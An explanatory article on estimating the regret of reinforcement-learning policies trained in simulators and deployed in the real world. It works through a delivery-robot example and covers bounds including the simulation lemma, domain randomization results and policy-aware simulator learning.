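# Estimating how far a simulator-trained policy falls short of the best real-world policy

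## The gap between a simulator-trained policy and the best real-world policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Much of this practice takes place in a simulator, a computer model of the setting where the program will later work, because practice on real machines is slow, costs money and damages equipment. When engineers move the finished decision rule into the real world, it tends to earn less than it did in the simulator. It also tends to earn less than the best possible rule would earn in the real world, and this second shortfall is called regret, or the optimality gap. Measuring the first shortfall is mostly a matter of running the rule in the real world for long enough. The second is hard to measure in principle, because nobody has the best real-world rule or knows what it would earn.

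### States, policies and values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a transition function P that gives the probability of every possible next state, and a probability distribution over first states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most versions add a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) and multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t. Others have no discount and stop after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon.

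A policy π is a decision rule. In its most general form, as Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it, a policy takes the whole record of states, actions and rewards so far and gives a probability for each action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy as well, so the theory works with expected returns:

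V^π(s) = expected return from state s when following π

Q^π(s, a) = expected return from state s after taking action a and then following π

V is the value function and Q is the action-value function. In the textbook's simplest example, navigation, an agent (the program that acts) moves one step at a time and earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches its goal. The value of a state is then γ^d, where γ is the discount factor and d is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal. With γ = 0.9, a five-step route is worth 0.59 and a ten-step route is worth 0.35.

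V∗(s) is the highest value any policy can attain from state s, and Q∗(s, a) is the highest value attainable after first taking action a. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single policy, without memory or randomness, attains V∗ in every state. The result assumes that the policy can see the full state. Robots often cannot, so their best policy may need memory or randomness.

### The simulator as a second environment

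A simulator is a second MDP that resembles the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation of the real dynamics (how states follow from actions) and the real observation model (what the sensors report in each state). Neither approximation is exact, and the paper holds that neither can be in realistic robotics. Most robot simulators treat links and joints as perfectly rigid, reduce contact to a few points, and leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load, reducing motor torque. A policy can score highly in the simulator by exploiting such errors.

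More favorable assumptions about the simulator make the mathematical analysis easier. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model the simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable parameters, such as friction or wind speed, and assume that the real world is one unknown member of that set.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can reach a loading bay by a ramp or a detour. In the simulator, the ramp is worth 10 and the detour 8, so the simulator-trained policy, π_sim, takes the ramp. But the simulator doesn't model rain. In reality, the ramp is dry with probability 0.9 and yields 10. When wet, it yields −20 because the robot slides off and someone has to retrieve it. The ramp's real average is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, while the detour yields 8 in any weather. Discounting doesn't matter here because there is only one decision.

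### Regret and the return drop

Let V_sim(π) and V_real(π) be the expected return of a policy from the start, in the simulator and in the real world, and let V∗_real be the best expected return available in the real world. Then:

regret = V∗_real − V_real(π_sim)

return drop = V_sim(π_sim) − V_real(π_sim)

The robot's return drops by 10 − 7 = 3 when π_sim moves from the simulator to the real world, but its regret is 8 − 7 = 1, because regret compares π_sim with the best policy in the real world. This regret assumes that the best policy, like π_sim, cannot distinguish a wet ramp from a dry one.

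Papers use these names inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use "sim-to-real gap" for regret, while *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses it for the return drop, which compares one policy's performance in the simulator and in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of the return drop the "performance gap" and reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the environments. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a benchmark paper, uses the term in a third way. It compares an agent trained in simulation with one trained in the real system, running both in the real system. This comparison is closer to regret, but it uses a reference policy in place of the optimal one. Since the reference policy cannot beat the best policy in its class, the difference can only understate the regret against that class, sampling error aside.

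The two quantities are related. If π_sim is optimal in the simulator, then V_sim(π_sim) equals V∗_sim, the best return available there, and a line of algebra gives

regret = return drop + (V∗_real − V∗_sim)

For the robot, the regret is 3 + (8 − 10) = 1. Measuring only the return drop omits the term in brackets. If the simulator overstates the best achievable return, as it does here, the return drop is larger than the regret and so is a cautious estimate of it. If the simulator understates the best achievable return, the return drop is too small, and a team that sees no drop may still have a poor policy. Telling which case applies requires knowing V∗_real, or at least whether it is above or below V∗_sim.

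A small return drop is therefore a poor goal on its own. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the performance gap. Read literally, this objective gives a perfect score to a robot that stays parked, since it earns 0 in both the simulator and reality, even though its regret is 8. Nobody trains such a robot, because training also pushes the return up, but the example shows that the criterion measures how well the simulator predicts the policy's return, not whether the policy is good.

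Conversely, an inaccurate simulator can still have an optimal policy that is also optimal in reality. A simulator used to choose between a ramp and a detour, for example, only has to rank the two correctly. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) points out that engineers usually build simulation models to predict the real world accurately, whereas policy training aims at task performance. The paper states that, for any stochastic real environment, one can in theory adjust the simulation so that its optimal policy is also optimal in reality.

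### What running the policy reveals

One of the two terms in the regret, V_real(π_sim), can be estimated by running π_sim in the real world many times and averaging the returns. Even this can be slow. Each trip up the ramp returns either 10 or −20, with a standard deviation of 9, so the average over 100 trips has a standard error of 0.9, nearly as large as the regret of 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 8,100 trips.

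More trips, however, provide no information about the other term, because the robot always takes the ramp and its records contain no detours. *UVIP* (Belomestny, Levin and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that even exact knowledge of V^π is no reliable guide to how far π is from optimal. Without further information, about all we have is an upper bound. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A policy that earns 60 then has a regret between 0 and 40, a range too wide to be useful for most purposes.

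A deterministic policy provides no evidence about the actions it rejects. A policy that occasionally took the detour at random would leave some evidence about it. How much that evidence can establish depends on coverage, meaning how well the records include the relevant states and actions.

### Best among which policies?

"The best real-world policy" is defined only relative to a set of candidate policies, called the comparator class. The robot's regret depends on the choice of class.

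The best policy that sees only what the robot sees takes the detour every time and earns 8, so the regret against it is 1. The best policy that can also see whether the ramp is wet takes the ramp on dry days and the detour on wet ones. It earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so the regret against it is 2.8. A better decision rule on the existing hardware could recover 1, and a perfect wetness sensor, with a policy that used it well, would add another 1.8.

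Policies with memory form a class in between. Suppose the ramp stays wet or dry all day and the robot makes ten trips a day. With memory, the robot can try the ramp in the morning and, if it slides off, take the detour for the remaining nine trips. A dry day then earns 100 and a wet day −20 + 9 × 8 = 52, for an average of 95.2 a day or 9.52 a trip. The regret of π_sim against this class is 2.52 a trip. Chen and colleagues emphasise history-dependent policies for this reason. They study domain randomisation, a training method that draws new simulator parameters for every episode. A policy without memory has to make the same choice in all environments that look alike, but one with memory can use the first few steps of an episode to identify the environment.

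The theorem that memory is unnecessary still holds, because it applies to policies that see the full state, which includes wetness. The problem arises when states that differ in reality look identical to the agent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent whose simulator contains no ambulances. The agent can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, but the right action differs, so no amount of practice in the simulator will teach it to act optimally in both.

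### Two ways to mark the error region

A single regret figure measures how much the policy loses, but not in which states. Locating the losses requires an error region, which is the set of states where regret exceeds a chosen threshold. There are two reasonable ways to score a state. All values here are real-world values.

state regret at s = V∗(s) − V^π(s)

action regret at s = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s))

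State regret is the total return the policy loses from state s onwards, compared with an optimal policy. Action regret is the loss from the policy's choice at s alone, assuming an optimal policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy chooses at random, action regret is the average over its choices.

The two scores agree on the wet ramp, where the best available value is 8 and the policy gets −20, a regret of 28. On the dry ramp, both scores are 0. The error region is therefore the wet state alone, but only a comparator that can observe wetness can identify it. For a comparator that can't, the wet and dry states are a single situation, "at the foot of the ramp", with a regret of 1.

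State regret and action regret can differ in states the robot passes through before it makes a mistake. Suppose the robot starts in a corridor where it can only roll forward, and learns the weather afterwards. Ignoring the discount, state regret in the corridor is 2.8, because the robot has a one-in-ten chance of later losing 28. Action regret there is 0, because rolling forward is the right action. With a threshold of 2, state regret marks both the corridor and the wet ramp, while action regret marks only the wet ramp. With a threshold of 5, state regret no longer marks the corridor.

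The general relation is a decomposition that appears in the proofs of *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). With a discount factor, and with s′ for the next state under the policy's own action, it reads

V∗(s) − V^π(s) = [V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s))] + γ · E[V∗(s′) − V^π(s′)]

State regret is the action regret at the current state plus the expected discounted state regret at the next state. The second term is never negative, so state regret is at least as large as action regret at the same state. So for any threshold, the action-regret region lies inside the state-regret region. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2019) uses the same inequality to derive a lower bound on regret.

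The choice between state regret and action regret depends on the use. State regret is better for deciding when a human operator should take over, because it gives warning before the mistake. Someone repairing the policy needs action regret, since state regret would lead them to spend their time on the corridor. The "rational value loss" in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) is a form of action regret. It compares the policy's action with the best action in the same state, and scores both with the Q∗ of the deployment environment.

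### The performance-difference identity

Action regrets add up to total regret, and the way they do so is the most useful piece of mathematics in the subject. Start from the decomposition above. Its last term contains the state regret at the next state, to which the same decomposition applies, and so on down the trajectory. Repeating the substitution without end leaves only action regrets:

V∗(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ g(s₀) + γ g(s₁) + γ² g(s₂) + … ]

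Here g(s) is the action regret at s, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that π itself passes through. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum turns them into proper averaging weights, and the result for the simulator-trained policy is

regret of π_sim = 1/(1 − γ) × average action regret over the states that π_sim visits in the real world

with earlier visits counting for more, according to the discount.

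The identity is a special case of a lemma that Kakade and Langford proved for any two policies in the same MDP in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) gives the proof step by step in the notation now common. Substituting π_sim and the optimal policy into its formula and reversing the sign gives the line above. With a fixed horizon, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears and regret is the sum of action regrets over the steps of an episode, as *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) shows. Qian and colleagues call the sum over a trajectory "expected rational value risk", which is the same quantity if their policy class allows the best action in every state.

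The robot's action regret is 0 when the ramp is dry, which happens nine times in ten, and 28 when it is wet, which happens one time in ten. The average is 2.8, which matches the earlier figure.

Small errors add up over long tasks. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so an average action regret of 0.05 produces a total regret of 5. The total doesn't show where the errors occur. An action regret of 0.05 in every state gives the same total as an action regret of 5 in states that make up one percent of the weighted visits and zero elsewhere. States that π_sim never reaches contribute nothing, whatever it would do in them, so a policy can have a large error region and still have no regret from its usual starting point.

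The identity also separates the states, which we can observe, from the action regret at each state, which we cannot. Running π_sim in the real world samples the states at the right frequencies, without any modeling. The regret contains Q∗, which depends on what an optimal policy would do next in an environment that nobody has solved. Qian and colleagues note that their measure usually cannot be computed in the deployment environment, because that environment is unknown. They instead use an average over training, scored with the training environment's Q∗.

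The lemma also holds with the roles of the two policies exchanged. The regret then equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of Q^π(s, π∗(s)) − V^π(s), where π is now π_sim and π∗ is the optimal policy. This form replaces Q∗ with Q^π, which a team could in principle measure by forcing one unusual action and then letting π_sim carry on. But the average now runs over the states that the optimal policy visits. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". The policy in use may have little room for improvement in the states it visits often and a great deal in states that only the optimal policy would visit. The team no longer needs to know Q∗, but it still doesn't know which states π∗ would visit or which actions it would choose in them.

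### The same records in three different worlds

In the ramp example without the corridor, suppose only the detour's real value changes, from 8 to 6. The robot never takes the detour, so its records still show 10 on dry days and −20 on wet days, with an average of 7, and the return drop is still 3. But taking the ramp is now the best policy among those that cannot see wetness, so the regret against that class falls from 1 to 0. The simulator-trained policy takes the better route even though the simulator's values for both routes are wrong.

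If rain instead makes the detour even worse, so that it yields 8 when dry and −25 when wet, the ramp is the right choice in both kinds of weather.

| | Detour worth 8 | Detour worth 6 | Detour worth 8 dry, −25 wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ramp records | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Return drop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Regret against policies that cannot see wetness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret against policies that can | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
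| Regret in the wet state | 28 | 26 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why looking through a policy's logs may not reveal its errors. The −20 on the wet ramp reflects a mistake in the first two worlds, but in the third no policy could do better there. A policy can also make a mistake where its return is good. This one earns a steady 10 on dry days, but if a third route were worth 15 when dry, the dry state would have a regret of 5 and would also belong in the error region.

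Low return and high regret are different properties of a state, and distinguishing them requires some information about the actions the policy did not choose. The simulator's estimate for the detour is 8, but its estimate of 10 for the ramp was off by 3, so the detour estimate may also be wrong.

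## Mathematical bounds from the size of the simulator's error

A bound on the simulator's error also bounds the regret. Nobody knows the best real-world policy, but its value in the simulator cannot exceed that of π_sim, and the simulator's error limits how far its real value can be from its simulated value. Researchers have derived several bounds from this argument, which differ in how they measure the simulator's error and in how much a team must know about the real world to use them.

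### Splitting regret into three terms

Let π∗_real be the best real-world policy. Start from the regret, V_real(π∗_real) − V_real(π_sim), then add and subtract the value that each of the two policies has in the simulator:

regret = [V_real(π∗_real) − V_sim(π∗_real)] + [V_sim(π∗_real) − V_sim(π_sim)] + [V_sim(π_sim) − V_real(π_sim)]

The first term is the amount by which the simulator underestimates the return of the best real-world policy. The second compares the two policies inside the simulator, and it is never positive if π_sim has the highest return there. If training stopped short of that optimum, the second term can be positive, but by no more than the shortfall. The third term is the return drop.

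For the delivery robot, the best policy that cannot see wetness takes the detour, which is worth 8 in both worlds. The three terms are 8 − 8 = 0, 8 − 10 = −2 and 10 − 7 = 3, and they add up to the regret of 1. The split also applies when regret is measured against the policy that can see wetness. In the rainless simulator, that policy always takes the ramp and earns 10, so the terms are −0.2, 0 and 3, and the regret is 2.8.

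Running π_sim, once in the simulator and once in reality, measures only the third term. The other two contain π∗_real. Since the second cannot be positive, dropping it leaves an upper bound:

regret ≤ [V_real(π∗_real) − V_sim(π∗_real)] + return drop

If the simulator does not underestimate the best real-world policy's return, the return drop alone is an upper bound on the regret. This condition may well hold for a simulator that leaves out rain, wear and sensor faults, but it may not hold for one that makes the floor more slippery than it is.

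### The simulation lemma

The standard way to bound the first term is the simulation lemma, which limits how much any policy's value can differ between two MDPs. It measures the simulator's error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the simulator's and the real world's probabilities for any set of next states. A distance of 0.01 means the simulator puts one percent of the probability on the wrong next states.

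Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both worlds, and that the total variation distance is at most ε for every state and action. Then for every policy π and state s,

|V^π_real(s) − V^π_sim(s)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The proof takes a few lines. Let G be the largest gap between the two values over all states. Both worlds pay the same reward now, so the gap at s is γ times the difference between two averages, the real average of V^π_real over next states and the simulated average of V^π_sim. Adding and subtracting the simulated average of V^π_real splits this difference into two parts:

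1. The real average of V^π_real minus its simulated average. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving ε of the probability changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The simulated average of V^π_real − V^π_sim. This is at most G, because no state has a larger gap.

Together they give G ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γG, and solving for G gives the lemma. If the simulator's rewards are also wrong by at most ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

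Applying the lemma to the first and third terms of the split gives

regret ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is useless, even though a simulator that puts 99 percent of the probability in the right place at every step would be excellent. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 19.8.

Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the simulator misplace a fresh ε of probability at each step without limit, so that after enough steps the misplaced share exceeds the whole. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t remains. With equal rewards, their bound on the gap for a single policy is

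1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

They also construct a pair of MDPs that reaches the bound exactly. In one, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the other, the same state has probability ε per step of moving to a state with zero reward. Doubling their bound to cover regret gives 99.5 for ε = 0.01 and 18.0 for ε = 0.001. The first figure is now just below the trivial limit of 100, and the second has barely changed.

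A better proof cannot tighten the bound much, because regrets of this size are possible. Suppose a factory must assign a machine permanently to one of two jobs, and γ = 0.99. In reality, job A pays 0.98 per step forever, but in the simulator the machine breaks down for good with probability 0.01 per step. Job B pays nothing in reality, but in the simulator each step has a probability of 0.01 of starting a permanent income of 1 per step. Job A is worth 98 in reality and 49.2 in the simulator. Job B is worth 0 in reality and 49.7 in the simulator, so π_sim chooses it and has a regret of 98. The simulator's transition probabilities are never off by more than 0.01, but the errors cause this large regret because their effects persist, and because they lower the value of the good job and raise that of the bad one. Few simulators will have errors that combine this badly, but ruling this case out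 requires a further assumption about the errors.

A team that has measured the return drop can get a tighter bound than doubling gives, because it needs the lemma only for the first term. With ε = 0.001, the regret is then at most the measured drop plus 9.0.

Total variation is also a poor measure of simulator error for many robots. If a deterministic simulator places an arm one millimeter from where it really ends up, the simulated and real distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as for an error of one meter.

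### Checking the simulator one step at a time

The ε in the lemma counts every error, including those with no effect on the return. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, count only errors about one function, the simulator's own optimal value function V∗_sim, which a team can compute. For each state they take the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V∗_sim at the next state, first with the real transitions and rewards and then with the simulated ones. In its simplest form, their result is

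regret ≤ (m₁ + m₂) / (1 − γ)

Here m₁ is the largest difference between the two calculations when π_sim picks the action, and m₂ is the largest difference when each calculation uses its own best action. The ramp problem has only one decision, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. Its values are m₁ = |7 − 10| = 3 and m₂ = |8 − 10| = 2, so the bound is 3 + 2 = 5, while the actual regret is 3 − 2 = 1. The bound is larger because it adds the two absolute values instead of subtracting one from the other.

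A bound based on the largest difference over all states can be too loose when extreme states dominate. In linear-quadratic control, where costs grow with the square of the distance from a target, the largest difference is typically infinite. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore divide the error in each state by a weight that is larger where costs are larger. They test this on a warehouse whose stock can range from −500 (unfilled orders) to 500. Real demand averages 4 items a day, while the approximate model assumes 5. Under the approximate model's policy, the stock soon settles between −8 and 2, and in that range the weighted bound is much tighter than the unweighted one. The weighted bound holds only if the policies involved satisfy a stability condition.

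Computing the bound requires m₂, and therefore the real average outcome of every action in every state, but it does not require V∗_real. Bozkurt and colleagues have in mind a true model that can be written down but takes a lot of computation to solve. In that case, one round of calculation in the true model replaces the many rounds needed to find its optimum. A team with a physical robot has no such model, and its logs contain only the actions the robot took.

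### Training on a set of simulators

Domain randomization, which trains a policy over a set of simulators, allows a different kind of bound. Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is somewhere in the set, but they do not need any particular simulator to be close to it. Training produces the policy, possibly one with memory, that has the highest average return over the set. Rewards are at most 1 per step and a task lasts H steps, so the regret cannot exceed H.

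Their central argument starts with a policy whose regret is at most C in each of the M simulators. The trained policy has the highest average return, and therefore the lowest average regret, so its average regret is also at most C and its total regret is at most M × C. Because regret is never negative, the trained policy's regret in any one simulator, including the one that is the real world, is also at most M × C. One candidate for a policy with a small C uses its memory to identify the simulator and then acts optimally for it.

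How quickly it can do so depends on how different the simulators are. If every pair differs by at least δ in the next-state probabilities of at least one state and action, the regret grows only with a power of log H. The price is a factor of 1/δ⁴, which is 10,000 for δ = 0.1. Without this separation, the regret is at most a constant times

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D, the diameter, limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy there is a set of simulators in which its regret is at least of order √(DMH). The growth with √H is therefore unavoidable, but the loss per step still shrinks as the task gets longer. By comparison, the fixed-horizon version of the simulation lemma grows with H².

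A finite diameter means that no mistake is permanent. The diameter is infinite if, for example, a robot can break itself beyond repair, and the regret can then be proportional to H, which is the worst possible up to a constant factor.

The formula is much more informative about how regret grows than about how large it is. With ten simulators, a diameter of ten steps and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound falls below the trivial limit H only for tasks longer than about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 decisions a second.

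In practice, teams draw friction, mass and similar parameters from continuous ranges, so the set is infinite and the chance of drawing the real world exactly is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace M with one over the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world, and they assume that the trained policy's value changes smoothly there. With ten parameters, if "close" means the correct tenth of each range, this probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the main part of the bound grows by a factor of ten billion.

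Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, make the same objection and change the training goal. Their policy minimizes the worst regret over the simulator set, whereas domain randomization minimizes the average. This removes the factor M from the argument above, because if some policy has a regret of at most C on every simulator in the set, the policy with the smallest worst case does too. They study linear-quadratic-Gaussian systems, in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, the controller sees only noisy measurements and the cost is quadratic. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order √(δ_E H), where δ_E measures the complexity of the simulator set and grows at most polynomially with the number of state, action and measurement variables. A lower bound of order √H shows that the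 dependence on the task length H is close to the best possible.

These results require strong conditions. The real system must settle on its own without control, which excludes a balancing robot or a hovering drone. The optimal controller for each simulator must stabilize that simulator, and the state estimates must be stable too. The notation also hides constants that depend on the system. The real world must again belong to the set of simulators. If it does, a team could skip the formula and directly calculate the policy's worst regret over the simulators, which would bound the real regret with no hidden constants.

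### Searching for the policy the simulator misjudges most

The methods so far take the simulator's error as given. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, try to reduce the part of it that matters. Simulators learned from data usually minimize average prediction error, and policy training then finds and exploits whatever errors remain. The paper proposes to minimize the largest value error over all policies instead:

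Δ = max over π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|

By the three-term split, the regret is at most 2Δ.

Finding the worst policy directly would require evaluating every policy in the real world. Dann and colleagues avoid this by adding up errors along the trajectory, much as the performance-difference identity adds up action regrets. A policy's value error is the discounted sum of the simulator's one-step errors about the next state's value, taken over the states the policy visits in the real world. Each one-step error is at most L × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, and L is the most that a policy's value in the simulator can change per unit of distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so if the simulator misplaces an arm by one millimeter,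 that counts as an error of one millimeter.

The sum of the W's along a trajectory has the form of a return, so the paper defines a new MDP, the Error-MDP. It has the real world's states, actions and transitions, but its reward at each step is the simulator's error W. Multiplying this MDP's optimal value by γL gives an upper bound on Δ. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a policy that attains the optimal value.

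The theorem is an inequality in one direction, although the paper calls this a duality. A policy can collect large model errors even when the simulator estimates its value accurately. For example, the paper treats a television showing static in the background as irrelevant detail. A simulator that leaves out the static can still value every policy correctly, so Δ = 0, but an agent in the Error-MDP would earn a high reward for watching the television.

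The training method repeats three steps. A critic network learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error. A data-collecting policy then seeks out situations where this estimate is high, and the simulator trains on what that policy finds. Dann and colleagues first compared this with ordinary model fitting on five control tasks. The initial data underrepresented sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over five runs.

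| Task | Sensitive regions, ordinary | Sensitive regions, policy-aware | All regions, ordinary | All regions, policy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

The error in sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum the average error rose, which is consistent with the model losing some accuracy in easy regions as it gained accuracy in difficult ones. But the ordinary model was trained only on the biased initial data, while the new method collected more, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better training goal from that of the additional data.

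A second experiment is fairer and comes closer to measuring regret. Both methods had one million steps in the "real" environment, but the baseline collected its data with a policy that sought ordinary reward. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each learned simulator and ran it in the real environment. Policies trained in the policy-aware simulators came close to the optimal return on all four tasks (cart-pole balancing, cart-pole swing-up, pendulum and reacher), while those trained in the baseline simulators failed on every task except balancing.

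In all these experiments, the "real" environment was a simulation. On a physical machine, the data-collecting policy would steer towards situations that the simulator predicts badly, including collisions and falls. The guarantee for a simulator trained on a fixed dataset also contains a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio of how often a policy would visit a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Because of how the paper counts visits, κ is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. It is infinite if the data omit any state-action pair that some policy would reach.

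### Inaccurate simulators with optimal policies

All these bounds start from the simulator's error, but a simulator only has to rank the actions correctly for π_sim to have zero regret. If a simulator assigned values of 13 to the ramp and 14 to the detour, when their real values are 7 and 8, π_sim would take the detour. The return drop would be 6 and the regret 0. The original simulator has smaller errors, 3 for the ramp and 0 for the detour, but it ranks the two routes in the wrong order.

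Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, work out when this happens. A model yields the optimal policy if and only if, in every state, the action with the highest Q∗ in the model also has the highest Q∗ in reality. They derive a condition on the model's predictions that guarantees this, provided the values involved stay finite:

real average of V∗_real(s′) − simulated average of V∗_real(s′) = the same constant for every state and action

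A model can be wrong about where the system goes next and still be optimal, as long as it misjudges the value of the next state by the same amount everywhere. A deterministic model can therefore be optimal for a random system.

Conversely, the model that fits the data best need not give the best decisions. The paper's example is a battery that buys electricity at a price of 2 and sells it at 1, with random fluctuations in local consumption and heavy penalties if the charge leaves its permitted range. A model that predicts the average next charge exactly still leaves out the fluctuations, which matter when the battery is nearly empty, and its optimal policy differs markedly from the true one. Predicting only the average works well when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, and nearly as well when a smooth system settles close to a target. It is less reliable for problems about money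 or energy, where the best policy often brings the system to a limit.

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* applies this idea by adjusting the simulator's parameters to improve the policy's real return, whether or not the simulator's predictions improve. In its quadcopter test, a second simulation again stood in for the real world. The simulated craft started with half the true mass of 33 grams, and the policy trained on it hovered in the wrong place. Adjusting the parameters brought the return close to the optimum, but the final simulated mass still differed from the true mass. The method finds only a local optimum and needs repeated trials in the target environment.

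A theorem in *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) applies to a planner that picks the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. To keep the choice close to optimal, the model must predict the cost of the best sequence well, but its permitted error on any other sequence grows linearly with how much worse that sequence is. For example, a simulator can be very wrong about the cost of driving off a cliff, as long as the predicted cost is still high enough that the planner avoids it. The simulator's error on the ramp was too large because it overvalued the ramp by 3 when the ramp was only 1 worse than the detour.

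Prediction error is therefore a weak guide to regret, since a small error can lead to high regret and a large one to low regret. The factory simulator was wrong by at most one percent per step and led to a regret of 98, while the quadcopter simulator had the wrong mass and led to almost no regret. The conditions that distinguish the two cases all refer to the real optimum, so they are more useful for explaining a good result than for predicting one.

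### What a team would have to know

Each result contains some quantities that a team can calculate from its simulators and others that only the real world could supply.

| Result | Known or computable | Unknown in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | γ and the range of rewards | ε, the largest one-step error over all states and actions |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | V∗_sim | The real average outcome of every action in every state |
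| Chen and colleagues, finite set | M, D and δ | Whether the set contains the real world; the constant in front of the formula |
| Chen and colleagues, continuous ranges | The complexity of the set | How likely a random draw is to land near the real world; how smoothly the policy's value changes there |
| Hu and colleagues | The complexity of the set and the stability of each simulator | Whether the set contains the real system; the hidden constants |
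| Dann and colleagues | L, if the simulator is smooth enough | κ, and the one-step errors outside the data |
| Anand and colleagues | Q∗ in the simulator | V∗_real |

With correct constants, the upper bounds are never below the true regret, but a team that estimates the constants loses this guarantee. For example, the ε of the simulation lemma is a maximum over all states and actions, while logs of π_sim cover only those it visited. The largest error in the logs is therefore likely to be too small, and a bound calculated from it may be below the true regret. More logs from the same policy do not solve the problem, because some simulator errors never appear in them.

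## Mathematical limits on what real-world data can reveal

A simulator can be wrong about which policy is best because of an error that never appears in a team's logs. Several theorems establish how much data a team would need to find such an error, and some show that no amount of the kind of data it is collecting would be enough. These theorems hold for every method of analysis because each proof uses possible worlds that produce identical or nearly identical records but have different optimal policies.

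### One wrong entry in the simulator

Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, considers a simulator whose rewards are right and whose next-state probabilities are wrong for only one state-action pair, but nobody knows which one. Jiang proves that in the worst case, even this simulator doesn't save much real-world practice, because the number of real trials needed to find a near-optimal policy still grows with the number of states.

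The proof uses the example of a grid with a wall across it. The wall has one gate, and beyond it is a reward of, say, 1. An episode ends when the agent hits the wall or reaches the reward. In the simulator the wall is solid, so the simulator is wrong about only one transition, the step through the gate. But every policy earns 0 in the simulator, so it can't help locate the gate. Each failed episode in the real world rules out only one wall segment, so finding the gate among 1,000 segments takes about 500 episodes on average.

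A policy trained in this simulator earns 0 there. Unless it happens to walk into the gate, it also earns 0 in reality, so its return drop is 0 and its regret is 1. Every logged step agrees with the simulator, even though every state on the near side of the wall has a state regret of 1 while there is still time to reach the gate. The simulation lemma gives no useful bound, because the simulator's error at the one state-action pair it gets wrong is as large as possible.

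A high predicted return isn't enough. Suppose the simulator has a gate in the wrong place. The team tries that gate, hits the wall and corrects the entry, so the simulator has a solid wall again. As Jiang points out, anyone could make such a simulator by placing the gate at random.

Jiang's remedy is to require that the simulator be "always optimistic", meaning that its best return is still at least V∗_real whichever of the wrong entries the team corrects. The team can then run the simulator's best policy in the real world, correct the entries for which it has enough data, retrain, and repeat until the measured return is close to the predicted one. At that point the regret is small, because the prediction is at least V∗_real.

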